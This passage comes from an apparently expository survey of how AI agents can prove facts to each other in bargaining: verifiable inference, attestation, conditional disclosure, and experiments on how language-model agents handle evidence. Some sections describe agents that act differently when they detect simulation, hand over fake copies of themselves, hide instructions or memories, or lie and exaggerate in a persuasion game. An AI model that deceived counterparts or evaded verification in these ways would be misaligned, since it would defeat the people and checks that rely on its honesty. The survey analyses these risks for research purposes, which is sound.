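They also prove that a protocol of this kind exists for any mechanism. Their pricing examples could run on a smartwatch. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on trade still applies, because hiding a mechanism doesn't stop either party from misstating their value. A price of 6 is also consistent with many costs, so the buyer doesn't learn whether the seller could have accepted less.

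### Proving what a neural network computed

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover much larger computations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The prover commits to the weights, runs the network and writes the computation as a set of equations. She then proves that she knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. The verifier's random challenges combine huge numbers of calculations into a few checks, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

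The verifier needs the input, the output and the commitment, but not the weights. He has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the prover or a chip maker. Checking usually takes seconds or less. Producing the proof requires a lot of computation because the proof must account for every intermediate value and because the arithmetic doesn't suit chips built for AI.

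The table shows the resources used by some recent systems, which ran on different hardware. The first two rows come from Xia and colleagues. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | What it proved | Time to prove | Multiple of plain computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | Not given |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes | About 1,000 |
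| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion parameters | 1.5 minutes | 41 to 50 |
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens, 401 billion parameters (16 billion used per token) | 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | 71 to 93 |

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. The AI company Anthropic presented FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only the model's single most likely next token after a given text.

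Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original 86 percent of the time. An agent would therefore have to bargain using the whole-number version if it wanted to prove where its offers came from.

A proof can also show that an action follows a rule. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, outlines a way to turn rules into equations. Suppose an agent may pay only the amount on an invoice, and only to supplier 3 or supplier 8. Its payment obeys the rule exactly when

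(payment − invoice)² + (supplier − 3)² × (supplier − 8)² = 0.

The sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and the product is zero if either supplier number matches. The agent could attach a proof that this equation holds to its payment without showing the invoice.

### Checking only a sample

A prover can save time by proving only part of a computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, split one run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts. The prover committed to the values passing between the parts, then proved the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes. If one of the other 161 parts had been false, the sample would have had a 1.9 percent chance of including it, and it would take 37 independent audits to raise that chance to one half.

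The random choice of which parts to check must come from a source outside the prover. If she can calculate it from her own commitment, she can keep changing the commitment until the sample misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a small model.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the proving time for model inference from minutes to milliseconds. The server commits to the value of every unit in the network. The verifier picks a random output and follows a random path back to the input, checking each unit against the units that feed into it. In their experiments, a server that secretly used a very different model failed this test every time. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof because it rests on statistical patterns in the networks they tested and doesn't cover small changes.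 The values the server discloses for these checks also reveal something about the model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples computations from models in the form that companies run. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering this tolerance to a tenth of the computation would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Sampling works best for a service that answers many queries and has a lot to lose if it is caught cheating. It is less useful in a single bargain. If a lie is worth 10 and the chance of catching it is 1.9 percent, the audit deters lying only if the liar would lose about 530 if caught.

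### Running the computation again

The receiver can also check a computation by repeating it. This takes about as much computing as the original run, but she needs the model's weights and the full input, including any private instructions. A company that sells access to a secret model won't share these.

The results may also differ even when the agent hasn't cheated. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and small rounding differences between machines can change a choice. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the repeatability of their outputs varied by a factor of 5.8. Where outputs are repeatable enough, random checks can limit cheating. If each check catches any departure in the output it examines, an agent that departs from its declared model 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 checks.

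If the receiver can't rerun the model herself, she can ask two servers to do it. Suppose they disagree about the result of a million-step computation. They compare their records at the halfway point. If the records match, the dispute lies in the second half, otherwise in the first. They then split the disputed half the same way, and after about 20 comparisons only one step is in dispute, which she can check herself. Anchuri and colleagues built a protocol of this kind. It requires at least one server to be honest, much as Milgrom and Roberts's naive buyer needs a rival seller.

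### Sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program inside and signs it. This signed statement, called an *attestation*, shows the receiver which program is running without revealing its private data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system for large models in which the main processor and the graphics chips each provide an attestation, and the links between them are encrypted.

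Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but the receiver has to trust the chip's maker and design. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) compares an agent's own signed log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and attestation to a sealed flight recorder. In a small experiment on an emulated chip, Sokolov tied a record of an agent's action to an attestation and a fresh random number. The attestation showed when the model's fingerprint had changed, and an old attestation failed when checked against a new random number. In practice, some systems leave the model out of the fingerprint, so their attestations don't show which model is running.

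Attestation also depends on keeping the chip's keys secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that extracted the secret that one generation of AMD server processors uses to derive its attestation keys. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes attestations for generative models, notes that an attacker who learned a signing key could try to forge these attestations.

An attestation is no longer hard evidence once someone can forge it. Suppose half of all goods are worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing, and sellers use attested test results to prove quality. If one in ten sellers of worthless goods can forge a result, an attested good is worth 91 on average instead of 100. If half of those sellers can, it is worth 67. Buyers could refuse attestations from a processor with a known flaw, but honest sellers who use that processor would then have no proof.

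### What bargainers still can't prove

Cost is a fairly small obstacle. If a 6.4-cent proof could establish quality in the running example, only goods worth less than about 13 cents (twice the cost of the proof) would go unproven. The larger obstacle is that these tools prove facts about data and computations, while the other side often wants to know something else.

Suppose a seller shows a commitment to a program that will accept any price above 40. This isn't hard evidence that the program is making her offers, because any seller can store that program while running another that won't accept less than 70.

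A proof that a program produced a particular output doesn't show where or when the program ran. Song notes that such a proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the computation, not which machine carried it out. A seller can solve this problem by attaching a proof or attestation to each offer, if the buyer ignores offers without one.

Agents have a harder time proving their owners' true limits. A buyer's agent may prove that its program never pays more than 60 for a piano, but the buyer could have entered 60 even if the piano is worth 90 to him. The programmed limit is therefore not the hard evidence of his value that unraveling would require. A bank balance shows only what he could pay. The tools work better for facts someone else has recorded, such as a test result or a supplier's invoice.

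A proven limit can still affect the bargain if the buyer can't change it, because the seller must then accept 60 or less or lose the sale. But the limit works as a commitment and doesn't reveal how much the buyer values the piano. If the seller's agent is also bound to a minimum of 70, the piano goes unsold even if she would have accepted 40.

It is also hard to prove that an agent has no other instructions. Zhou's certificates become invalid if an agent's tools change, but by design they stay valid when its memories or preferences change. An owner could therefore tell the agent to hold out for more without affecting its certificate. Song's scheme covers hidden instructions given to the model, but it can't show that the owner isn't using a second agent to make other offers. A host could also run the same agent ten times and show only the most favourable result.

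Unraveling in Milgrom's model would require the agent to prove that it has disclosed all its instructions. Without such proof, an agent with no secret instructions looks the same as one that has them.

A proof that certain weights produced a certain reply doesn't show what goals those weights encode or what they would produce in another situation. Gabbay's certificates can show that an action meets a formal rule, but not that the rule is the right one. A spending limit is easy to write as an equation, but a promise not to exploit what the other side reveals is much harder.

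Tests of behaviour provide partial evidence of an agent's goals. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves how well a committed model performs on inputs chosen by an auditor. One such test on a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. Because the auditor chooses the inputs, the model's owner can't run many tests and show only the best. But models with different goals may give the same answers, so a good result, like a coarse certificate, doesn't separate them. Full unraveling would require evidence that distinguishes an agent with better goals from others with the same result. As long as no agent can provide such evidence, the other side has no reason to treat silence about goals as bad news.

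## Conditional disclosure between AI agents and its limits

Sometimes a party can prove the fact that matters to a bargain only by also revealing something the other side could use against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) illustrate this in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* with two countries on the verge of war over a territory.

Only the first country knows whether its army is strong or weak. A strong army would win the war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. The territory is worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1, so a strong country expects 0.6 from a war and a weak one expects 0.2. Its rival, whose strength both countries know, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a share of the territory.

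A share of 0.6 would satisfy either type and leave the rival with 0.4. A share of 0.2 would satisfy only a weak country. If the country is weak, the rival then keeps 0.8. If it is strong, the two fight, and the rival expects 0.3 minus 0.1, or 0.2. When the rival thinks the country is strong with probability *q*, the low offer is better for it if

0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) > 0.4,

which is true whenever *q* is below two thirds. In that case the rival makes the low offer, and a strong country goes to war. The war costs 0.2 in total, which the two sides could have shared.

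If the strong country could prove its strength, the rival would offer 0.6 and there would be no war. But inspectors assessing the army would also discover its weak point. The rival knows the weak point is in one of two places, but it doesn't attack because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection it would know which place to attack, and it could do so even if the two sides had settled. Suppose the attack would reduce the strong country's payoff by 0.1. Disclosing would then leave it with 0.5, less than the 0.6 it can expect from fighting, so it refuses the inspection. Since strong countries refuse too, the rival can't take refusal as a sign of weakness, and unraveling never starts.

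The difficulty arises because the country must disclose everything or nothing. If it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, a strong country would do so, and others would infer that a silent country was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face similar problems, because an agent may be unable to prove one fact about itself without sharing its source code or all the weights of its neural network.

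### Disclosure with conditions

The country could instead agree to an inspection only if the rival first makes a binding promise to offer a share equal to the country's proven chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. A strong country then gets 0.7 and the rival 0.3, so each is 0.1 better off than in a war. If the inspectors find a weak army, the country gets 0.3 and the rival 0.7.

This is *conditional disclosure*. It works only if the rival can't break its promises once it has seen the weak point.

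DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise the idea to any number of parties. Each party hands its decisions to a commitment device, such as a contract or a computer program, which determines what the party discloses and does depending on the devices the others have chosen. They prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that the threat of punishment can sustain a wide range of outcomes. An outcome can occur in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. It is feasible if the parties could bring it about with some joint plan, which may use a shared random signal. It is individually rational here if every type expects at least as much as it could secure against all the other parties acting together to punish it.

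To prove this, they pick any such outcome and suppose that everyone chooses a device with these instructions:

1. If all the others have chosen the agreed devices, disclose my type to them and play my part in the outcome.
2. If one party has chosen a different device, disclose nothing to that party and help the others punish it.

A party that switched to another device would be punished, which would leave it no better off than the agreed outcome. The punishers must hide their types from the punished party, because it might otherwise use the information to protect itself. For that reason, the devices Peters and Szentes studied in 2012, which disclose unconditionally, support fewer outcomes. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a party less than it could secure under punishment, because it would do better to ignore the agreement.

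These outcomes don't have to be incentive compatible. A weak country would rather have 0.7 of the territory than 0.3, so if the countries could only talk, it would claim to be strong. Forges proved a similar folk theorem in 2013 for devices that can't disclose evidence, and the outcomes in that theorem do have to be incentive compatible. With conditional disclosure, the country's share depends on what the inspectors find. A weak country can't make them find a strong army, and if it refuses to let them in, the rival's device punishes it.

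Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on trade therefore doesn't apply here. The piano's owner and her buyer could use such devices to bind themselves to the split-the-difference rule, so nobody else would have to impose it.

Conditional disclosure can help even when nobody has a weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two firms competing for a prize in an auction where both pay their bids, whoever wins. Suppose each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm that values the prize at 60 bids 18. It wins 60 percent of the time, for an average profit of 18. If both firms instead disclose on the condition that the one with the lower value bids nothing and the other makes only a token bid, the same firm's average profit is nearly 36. In the first equilibrium, the two firms' bids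 together use up half of what the prize is worth to the winner on average.

### Peace is only one of the equilibria

The folk theorem shows that efficient equilibria exist, but it doesn't show that agents will reach one. In the war example, war is also an equilibrium. If each country has committed to fight whatever the other does, neither can gain by changing its own commitment.

The two sides may also want different peace agreements. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the country is strong. Without disclosure, the rival makes the low offer and expects a payoff of 0.62. Under an agreement that sets shares equal to the chances of winning, it expects only 0.58. It would accept that agreement only if threatened with war in every case, which would leave it with 0.48.

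An agreement that gives a strong country 0.65 and a weak one 0.2 would be better than no disclosure for both the rival and a strong country. But a weak country would rather hold out for 0.3. Each side therefore has a reason to commit to the agreement it prefers, and if their commitments don't match, they may fight even though both would disclose everything under the right terms.

### Programs that simulate each other

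The devices in the proof cooperate only with one another. They treat any device with different code as a deviation and punish it, even if it would behave in exactly the same way. This is a serious drawback for agents from different developers. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), the published version of the paper, therefore describes a program that evaluates others by their behaviour.

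It builds on a program that Caspar Oesterheld designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With a small probability, Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other player's program and does whatever that program does. Without the unconditional step, two copies would simulate each other forever.

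DiGiovanni and Clifton's program simulates the other program to check whether it would disclose its owner's type and play its part in the agreed outcome. If it would do both, the first program does the same. Otherwise, it punishes the other program. At each level of simulation, the program discloses or cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, *ε*, and a shared random signal ensures that all copies do this together. The signal doesn't reveal how many levels deep a simulation is, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then cheat in the real bargain.

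The unconditional steps make the program slightly exploitable. If *u* is the largest payoff anyone can get, a cheat can gain at most

*u*[(1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1].

With *ε* at 1 percent, the bound on a cheat's gain is about 2 percent of *u*. A smaller *ε* would lower the bound, but the programs would have to simulate each other more deeply. They are sure to stop only when the unconditional step comes up at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average if *ε* is 1 percent. Raising *ε* to 10 percent cuts the average to 110 levels but raises the bound to 23 percent of *u*.

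A party that shares its program may also give away its private information, since the other side can look for it in the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the agent's strategy separate from its private data. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other's code in full, but they report back only what the agents' commitment devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

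In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet had the transparency and commitment abilities that their theorem assumes. They also left open how to build a program with these abilities from neural networks, whose commitments may be hidden in their weights.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

A similar box could help inventors. A buyer won't pay for an idea before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay afterward. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this *disclosure paradox* in 1962. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. After revealing his clock, he spent forty years trying to get his full reward from the officials in charge of it.

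Suppose an invention is worth 80 with a buyer's investment but only 40 if the inventor develops it alone. If she describes it, the buyer can take it for nothing, so she keeps it to herself and 40 of its value is lost. A non-disclosure agreement might protect her, but she would have to detect any misuse and prove it in court. Stephenson and colleagues propose that AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed area of a processor described in the previous section:

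1. The inventor gives her agent the invention, and the buyer gives his agent a budget.
2. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which works out what it is worth.
3. The agents negotiate a price.
4. If both accept, the buyer receives the invention and the inventor receives the money. If either refuses, the TEE deletes everything.

If the agents split the gain equally, the buyer pays 60 and each side is 20 better off. The inventor's agent has no reason to hide anything, because the buyer can't use what his own agent has seen unless he pays. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with a secure TEE and agents that make no mistakes, the inventor discloses everything and the sale goes through.

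The equal split is an assumption. A buyer who gave his agent only 45 to spend might get this invention for 45, since the inventor would otherwise make 40. But the buyer would lose any invention whose owner could make more than 45 alone. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the inventor could guard against this tactic by requiring the buyer to reveal his budget first.

They considered zero-knowledge proofs but found two problems with proving an invention's properties one at a time. First, the buyer may not know which properties to ask about. In their example, he buys an elephant, having seen proof only that the "machine" can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel. Second, the proof itself may reveal too much. During the Second World War, proof that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even if it had revealed nothing about the method.

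### How valuable a secret the box can hold

The companies that run the TEEs might steal a sufficiently valuable invention. To make this harder, the parties can split the secret among several companies so that it takes at least *k* of them to reconstruct it. Suppose *k* companies conspire to steal a secret worth *V*, the chance of detection is *P*, and each would lose *C* if caught. Theft doesn't pay if

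(1 − *P*) × *V*/*k* ≤ *P* × *C*.

Stephenson and colleagues consider five companies, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They put the chance of detection at 4.4 percent and the loss at $7.5 billion, their estimate of the value of each company's TEE business. The arrangement can then protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. If an invention is worth more than that, the inventor discloses only as much as the arrangement can protect.

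The paper describes these assumptions as somewhat ad hoc, and the limit depends heavily on them. The 4.4 percent figure is based on the assumption that a conspiracy is much easier to detect than three separate break-ins. If a conspiracy were no easier to detect, the chance would be 1.5 percent and the limit about $340 million. With a single company and the same loss, the limit would be $38 million. The formula also covers only thieves with a TEE business to lose, which excludes an outside attacker who extracts a chip's keys.

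### When the agents make mistakes

Real agents may also misjudge the price. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the buyer's agent tries to pay the agreed share of an invention's value but misses by a random amount. The inventor's agent rejects any underpayment, and the buyer's budget limits overpayment.

Suppose inventions are worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and inventors can realise half of the value alone. The agreed price is then 75 percent of the value. If errors are spread evenly around zero, the model implies that the buyer still gains on average as long as no error exceeds 25. A budget of 75 raises this limit to about 29. But half of all deals fail however small the errors are, because half of the errors are underpayments.

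Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is surprisingly robust, and they give a case in which the buyer can tolerate errors larger than the value of the best invention. But in that case the inventor alone could realise no more than 9 percent of the value. They also assume that errors are no larger for complicated inventions than for simple ones, although complicated inventions are presumably the hardest for an agent to price.

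### Agents that forget

After a failed negotiation, the invention can be deleted from the memory of the buyer's agent, whereas a human buyer couldn't forget it on request. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) examine what else parties could achieve if they could commit to forgetting. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves its user aware of having taken it. An AI agent could achieve a similar effect by running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that deletes chosen information. Without such a safeguard, the agent might keep a hidden copy.

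In the war example, the rival's inspector could assess the army, report its strength and then forget where the weak point is. The rival would not need to promise not to attack, because it wouldn't know where to strike. Schlegel and Sun propose a similar exchange in which each country's general inspects the other's weapons before they negotiate.

Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that sells to the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is the same both days and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the shop remembers him, it charges 30 on the first day. It then charges 60 on the second day if he bought and 30 if he didn't. Customers with values between 30 and 60 refuse the first offer to avoid the higher price, and the shop earns an average of 45 over the two days. If it forgets him overnight, it charges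 50 on both days and earns an average of 50 in total.

However, the shop's forgetting lowers the customer's average gain from 32.5 to 25. He loses more than the shop gains, so the total gains from trade fall.

Forgetting can also help a bargainer get a better price. In another example, a carpet seller asks for $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Each might be a stubborn type who never gives in, so both wait to see whether the other will. If the buyer keeps taking the pill, he forgets how long he has been waiting. The seller then can't wear him down, and there is an equilibrium in which the seller accepts $4,000. Schlegel and Sun consider the case in which only the buyer has the pill. If the seller could make himself just as hard to wear down, they might never agree.

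### True copies and fakes

All these schemes require an agent to know what it is dealing with. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton suggested that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities as broad as a person's, could let each other inspect copies of themselves. A reader objected that an agent might hand over a fake copy with peaceful goals while the original kept different ones.

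One of the essay's authors agreed that this was an important question and that the case for optimism can be overstated. He knew of no work on code-reading agents that explained how one could get enough evidence that the code it read was genuine. The essay had assumed that AGIs might solve the problem in ways people can't anticipate. But he acknowledged that they might also find unexpected ways to deceive each other, and he didn't know which ability would grow faster.

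Attestation resolves only part of the objection, since the owner may still have another agent elsewhere. Another reader suggested that a third party could run the agents on its own server and vouch for them. The agents would then need to trust the third party, but DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices were meant to make such trust unnecessary.

### Why agents might still fight

Clifton points out that even if AGIs could eventually verify each other, early ones might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design more transparent successors. An agent that could build such a successor might also decide not to take the time, because a rival would gain a decisive lead in the meantime.

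Some facts may always be too complex to prove. Clifton imagines large civilisations of AGIs whose willingness to fight depends on so many details that it can only be discovered by running resource-intensive simulations of how they would act. Even then, the other side might not be able to check that the simulation used the real details.

Proof also can't resolve a clash between commitments. One agent may commit to accepting no less than half of a resource before it learns that the other has committed to demanding 70 percent. Both commitments may have been reasonable given what each agent expected the other to do. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how this can happen between agents that have no private information and make only credible commitments. It doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium.

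An agent in this model may even refuse to find out what the other has committed to. If Bob knows that Alice won't see his commitment to a high demand, he has less reason to make it, because it can't make her give in. But Bob can ignore Alice's commitments for the same reason, and both may then commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni doesn't expect private information to change which remedies for conflict between AIs are most promising.

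Clifton suggests that agents could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a second bargaining procedure to use if their first demands clash. The second procedure could fail in the same way, so they might need a third.

Disclosure and commitment help only when both sides want to avoid conflict. A spiteful agent may count the other side's losses as a gain, which can offset its own losses from fighting. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would see no downside to conflict, but even mild spite leaves fewer agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. Training could produce spite by rewarding agents for outperforming their opponents, because an agent can then raise its relative score by harming them.

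Clifton also warns that partial progress toward commitment and disclosure could make conflict worse, even if perfecting them would eliminate some causes of conflict. Suppose an agent can demand 20 from another and threaten an attack that would cost the attacker 30. If targets believe the threat and give in half the time, the agent loses 5 on average by making the threat and attacking those who refuse, so it makes no threats. If better technology makes the threat more credible and targets give in 80 percent of the time, the agent gains 10 on average. It then makes threats at every opportunity, and a fifth of them end in an attack. The attacks would stop again only if every target believed the threat.

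Better proof can also backfire, as in the earlier market where trade fell once more sellers had evidence of quality.

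## How language-model agents handle evidence

Proof helps two bargaining agents only if the one that receives it responds sensibly. Most current AI agents are language models, which learn about their surroundings only from the text they are given. Researchers have begun to test how these agents respond to evidence.

### Trust in a sealed environment

Stephenson and colleagues' sealed negotiation works only if the inventor's agent will describe the invention. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether ten language models would do so. Each model acted for an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for the full technical details. Another model scored the reply from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything). They ran each of the ten models five times on every combination of ten inventions and four versions of the prompt, for 2,000 runs in total.

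The four versions differed in what the agent read about its security. In one, it read that it was outside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and that its messages might leak. In another, it read that it was inside a TEE. In the other two, it read that it was inside a TEE and also had to call a tool to check the attestation, which passed in one version and failed in the other.

| Model | No TEE | TEE claimed | Check passed | Check failed |
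|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

On average, an unverified claim that a trusted execution environment was in use raised disclosure far more than a successful check did, although a dishonest host could make the same claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the behavior the scheme needs, since it hardly reacted to the claim but disclosed much more after the check passed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed less after the check passed than when they believed they had no protection. They disclosed nothing in at least half of those runs, so the instruction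 to run a check may itself have made them more cautious.

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after the claim alone. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. Some of the models' caution about passed checks is reasonable, because the agent sees only text reporting the pass. A host who wanted to steal the invention could fake that text but would have no reason to fake a failure. A pass would be hard evidence only if it came from a checker that the host didn't control.

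The experiment used no real TEE or attestation. It measured trust by disclosure, but an agent might trust its surroundings and still withhold details to get a better price. The prompt also summarised Stephenson and colleagues' argument for disclosing inside a TEE, so agents without that explanation might behave differently. Bottazzi and Park had earlier let agents negotiate under similar guarantees in the board game Diplomacy, and the agents formed fewer and weaker alliances than they did without the guarantees.

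### When only some claims can be checked

Real negotiators mix facts the other side can check with claims it can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game based on this mixture. The sender is a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller. It knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and decides which to mention and what to say about them.

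The receiver has tools for checking half of the facts, but it can make only two to four checks in the small game and three to eight in the large one. Some of the tools are unreliable. The receiver then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out. Its reward rises with the accuracy of its estimates and falls with each check. The sender is rewarded when the receiver is right about some facts and overestimates others. It loses some reward for each claim it makes, and it loses its whole reward for persuasion if a reliable check exposes a lie.

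Five models played both roles. Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking were the strongest senders, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini were the strongest receivers. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models skilled in one role tend to be weak in the other. Five models are too few to establish that, and one of them, GPT-4.1 mini, did badly in both roles. As a receiver, its estimates of the facts were about as accurate as the others', but it spent more than twice as much on checks as any other model.

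To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers varied the rules for one pair, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When the sender could make claims freely and the receiver couldn't check them, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw whether each claim was true, the sender mostly stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checking and least accurate with no checking.

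### Do language models treat silence as bad news?

A sender that can omit facts but can't lie about those it mentions is in nearly the same position as Milgrom's salesman. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far below average receivers placed the missing facts, to see whether they were sceptical of omissions. In the small game, all five models were slightly pessimistic, with scores between 0.03 and 0.10. In the large game, every sender omitted at least half of the facts, weighted by importance. Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0 as receivers, so they treated a missing fact as typical, which is the same mistake the naive buyer makes when he pays 50 whenever he hears nothing.

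Full scepticism would be wrong here, because claims cost money and the sender doesn't want to inflate every fact. But GPT-5 mini's scepticism also changed in the wrong direction. The model became more pessimistic as claims became harder to check, and was least pessimistic when the sender had to be truthful about everything it mentioned, which was when Grok was hiding the unfavourable facts. This is the most direct evidence here about unraveling, but it comes from a single pair of models.

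The researchers also tried to improve the Grok receiver without retraining it. They found which receiver had done best in each recorded game, calculated how often it checked each kind of claim and how much it spent, and put these figures into Grok's prompt. In the large game, Grok's average payoff rose by 6.5 percent, and its shortfall from the best recorded receivers shrank by 23.6 percent. In the small game, its payoff rose by 0.8 percent and its shortfall shrank by 5.1 percent.

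Grok did better mainly because it spent less on checks, so the method didn't make it more sceptical of silence. Because the test reused the senders' original messages, it couldn't show whether senders would have lied more if they had expected fewer checks.

### Buying from an expert

A customer can see what a seller has done and still not know whether it was the right thing to do, as when a patient knows which treatment he received but not which one he needed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) place language models in such a market.

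Four experts compete for four customers, each of whom is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one. A cure is worth 10. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only small problems. An expensive treatment costs 6 and cures both. Customers who don't go to an expert get 1.6. Without regulation, an expert can supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. With *verifiability*, the customer sees which treatment he got and pays its price, but he still can't tell which he needed.

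In theory, verifiability is enough to keep experts honest. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way, so they have no reason to mislead customers. Customers should look for such prices, and competition should force experts to offer them.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role in markets that met only once, no customer approached an expert, with or without verifiability, but all of them did when experts had to cure the problem. People playing a similar game achieved 61 percent of the possible income without verifiability, 65 percent with it, and 84 percent when experts had to cure the problem.

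Erlei and Meub had the same GPT-5.1 agents trade for 16 rounds. Most customers learned to take part, but they chose by price and ignored what the prices implied about the expert's incentives. The table covers markets where customers couldn't recognise an expert from earlier rounds. It shows the share of possible gains that traders achieved, counting only gains beyond what customers could get by staying away. The human figures come from an experiment published by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter in 2011.

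| Traders | Without verifiability | With verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, experts with no stated aim | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, experts told to maximise their own payoff | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, experts told to care only about fairness | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, experts told to maximise the joint payoff | 87% | 95% |

The fall in efficiency from 47 to 9 percent probably overstates the harm from verifiability. Experts with no stated aim gave nearly everyone the cheap treatment, which should cure the half of customers who have small problems. The reported payoffs imply that it cured about 63 percent of treated customers in the market without verifiability and only 40 percent in the market with it, so more of the customers treated in the first market apparently had small problems. If the cure rate had been one half in both markets, efficiency would have been about 25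 percent without verifiability and 31 percent with it. The figures for self-interested experts have the same flaw.

The language-model experts undertreated almost every customer who had a big problem, with or without verifiability. Human experts undertreated 73 percent of such customers without verifiability and 53 percent with it. A one-sentence instruction to care about fairness or the joint payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment by the language models.

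Customers would therefore gain a lot from knowing an expert's instructions. In another of Erlei's experiments, human experts could delegate to an AI and choose its objective. When human customers could see that objective, experts whose AI aimed to maximise the joint payoff attracted most of the business, and these markets outperformed purely human ones. But the experimenter guaranteed that the displayed objective was real, and agents trading outside a laboratory don't yet have such proof.

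### Warnings without proof

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could communicate only by talking. Four agents, each a different model, choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food. A food room gives 2 points to an agent alone in it, 1 point each to two agents that share it, and nothing to a larger group. Any agent that enters the fourth room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is. It could falsely warn the others about a food room to keep them out, so they have some reason to doubt its warnings.

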